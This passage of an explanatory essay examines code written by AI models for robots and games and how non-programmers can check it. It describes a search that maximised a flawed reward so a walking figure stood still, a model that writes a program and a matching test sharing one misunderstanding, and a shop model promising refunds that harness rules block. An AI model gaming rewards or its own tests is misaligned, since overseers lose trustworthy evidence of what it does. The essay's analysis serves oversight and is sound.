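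Stronger models need less help of this kind. *OpenRUA* (2026) gives a coding agent the robot's own interface, some documentation and basic tools, and the agent writes the rest. Li and colleagues report that with Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99 percent of attempts on the *CaP-X* tests. Results varied more in *CodeActionBench* (2026), which withholds specialist help with seeing and grasping, with nine agent set-ups achieving success rates from 3 to 73 percent on 25 simulated tasks. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which a library of ready-made skills raised a weaker model's success rate from 11 to 63 percent, but restricting the strongest model to that library lowered its rate from 92 to 61 percent.

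Writing their own code in place of commands like "put the cup in the box" helps the strongest models, but it may make their programs harder for non-programmers to correct. The command is easy to read and change, while the code that replaces it will contain a good deal of geometry.

### A readable program with the wrong goal

A readable program can still do the wrong thing because the search that produced it was maximising the wrong score. Ahmed and colleagues' controller for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, scored 473 points, yet it typically finished 44 centimetres behind where it started. The reward included points for every step on which the figure stayed up. It earned 512 points this way and lost some of them through the rest of its behaviour.

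Suppose a figure earns 1 point for each time step it stays upright and 1 point for each metre it moves forward. A figure that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000. One that runs 60 metres and falls after 300 steps earns 300 + 60 = 360. A search that compares these scores will keep the figure that stands still, although anyone watching would prefer the one that runs.

Nobody has tested whether readers would notice this fault in the program. It would be hard to find in a controller like the one for HalfCheetah. The weights are in a separate table, so a controller that runs and one that stands still could have the same text. Even in a program made of plain rules, a reader would have to notice that no rule moves the figure forward. The marketing and sales professionals who looked for mistakes in an AI's analyses often overlooked missing steps of this kind.

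Watching the figure for a few seconds would expose the fault, and so would reporting the distance it covered. Reading the reward would also help, because it is a short formula like the program. Someone who sees that standing still earns points can guess that the search might find a program that does this. Software for non-programmers should therefore show the reward beside the program and let people correct both. If they correct only the program, the next round of learning may undo their work, because standing still would continue to earn more points.

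### Programs around a general language model

A general language model's behaviour doesn't fit in a small program. A Pong controller turns a few numbers into one of three actions, but a language model accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply. The networks that researchers have converted into short programs did much narrower tasks.

Language models often lose games by making illegal moves, which caused 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had this model write a program that checks each move before it is played, and revise the program after mistakes. In tests on 145 text games, the finished programs prevented every illegal move.

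For 16 one-player games, Lou and colleagues had the model write a program that plays the whole game by itself. These programs earned an average reward of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The difference is small, but the programs cost almost nothing to run. The researchers didn't attempt this for two-player games, where good play often depends on reasoning about the opponent. They left out nine games because the moves are free text or conversation, as in Mafia, where players have to persuade one another.

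For open-ended work, people can still write code around the model. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, survey this *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, permissions and checks. They point out that what people want and how the model reasons internally are not code, though code can act on parts of both. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers and adds this rule to the payment software:

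```
if the refund is over $100 and no manager has approved it: block the payment
```

The shop's manager can lower the 100 to 50, and the new limit applies whatever the model writes. But the rule controls only the payment, so the model can still promise a customer $80 that the shop won't pay. Preventing that requires a check on the wording, such as one of SCOPE's questions, which a second model has to answer. No line in the harness lets the manager change how the first model reasons about complaints.

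### Who checks the code?

A program still helps the user even when an unreadable language model wrote it. The program stays the same until someone changes it, so its behaviour in a test is good evidence of how it will behave in the same situation later. A model that chooses each action afresh may respond differently to the same request. A thirty-line program also can't contain many unwanted rules, though a large library can.

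A user who can't code, however, depends on others for part of the checking. The easiest solution is for the model to write its own tests, but Li and colleagues warn that a program and a test written by the same model may reflect the same misunderstanding. If the user says "clear the table", the model might write a program that pushes everything onto the floor and a test that checks whether the table is empty, which the program would pass.

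A separate model can judge the result, but not very reliably. On FailBench, which tests how well models judge whether robots have succeeded, the best of 13 systems had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognised. If it was equally good at recognising both, it would mistake 23 of every 100 failures for successes.

Mazza and Levi add an invented case to SCOPE's training examples only if two readings of the written rules give the same answer. But Claude Opus 4.8 does both readings, so both could get a rule wrong in the same way. They acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on this model's reading, and that verifying such programs remains an open problem.

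A formal proof can rule out some faults completely, but only those somebody has thought to specify. Specifications can also be wrong. In about a quarter of the failed attempts that *OpenRUA* analysed, the benchmark's test for success either contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction didn't mention.

The user is the best judge of whether the machine does what they wanted. Without reading code, they can choose situations, watch what the machine does and decide which of two conflicting rules should win. But they can't confirm that what the program calls "danger" measures danger in every case, or that no other rule overrides the one that stops a robot's arm. If the robot works near people, a programmer or independently written software has to check both. An English summary of the program can't replace that check, because a language model usually writes the summary too.
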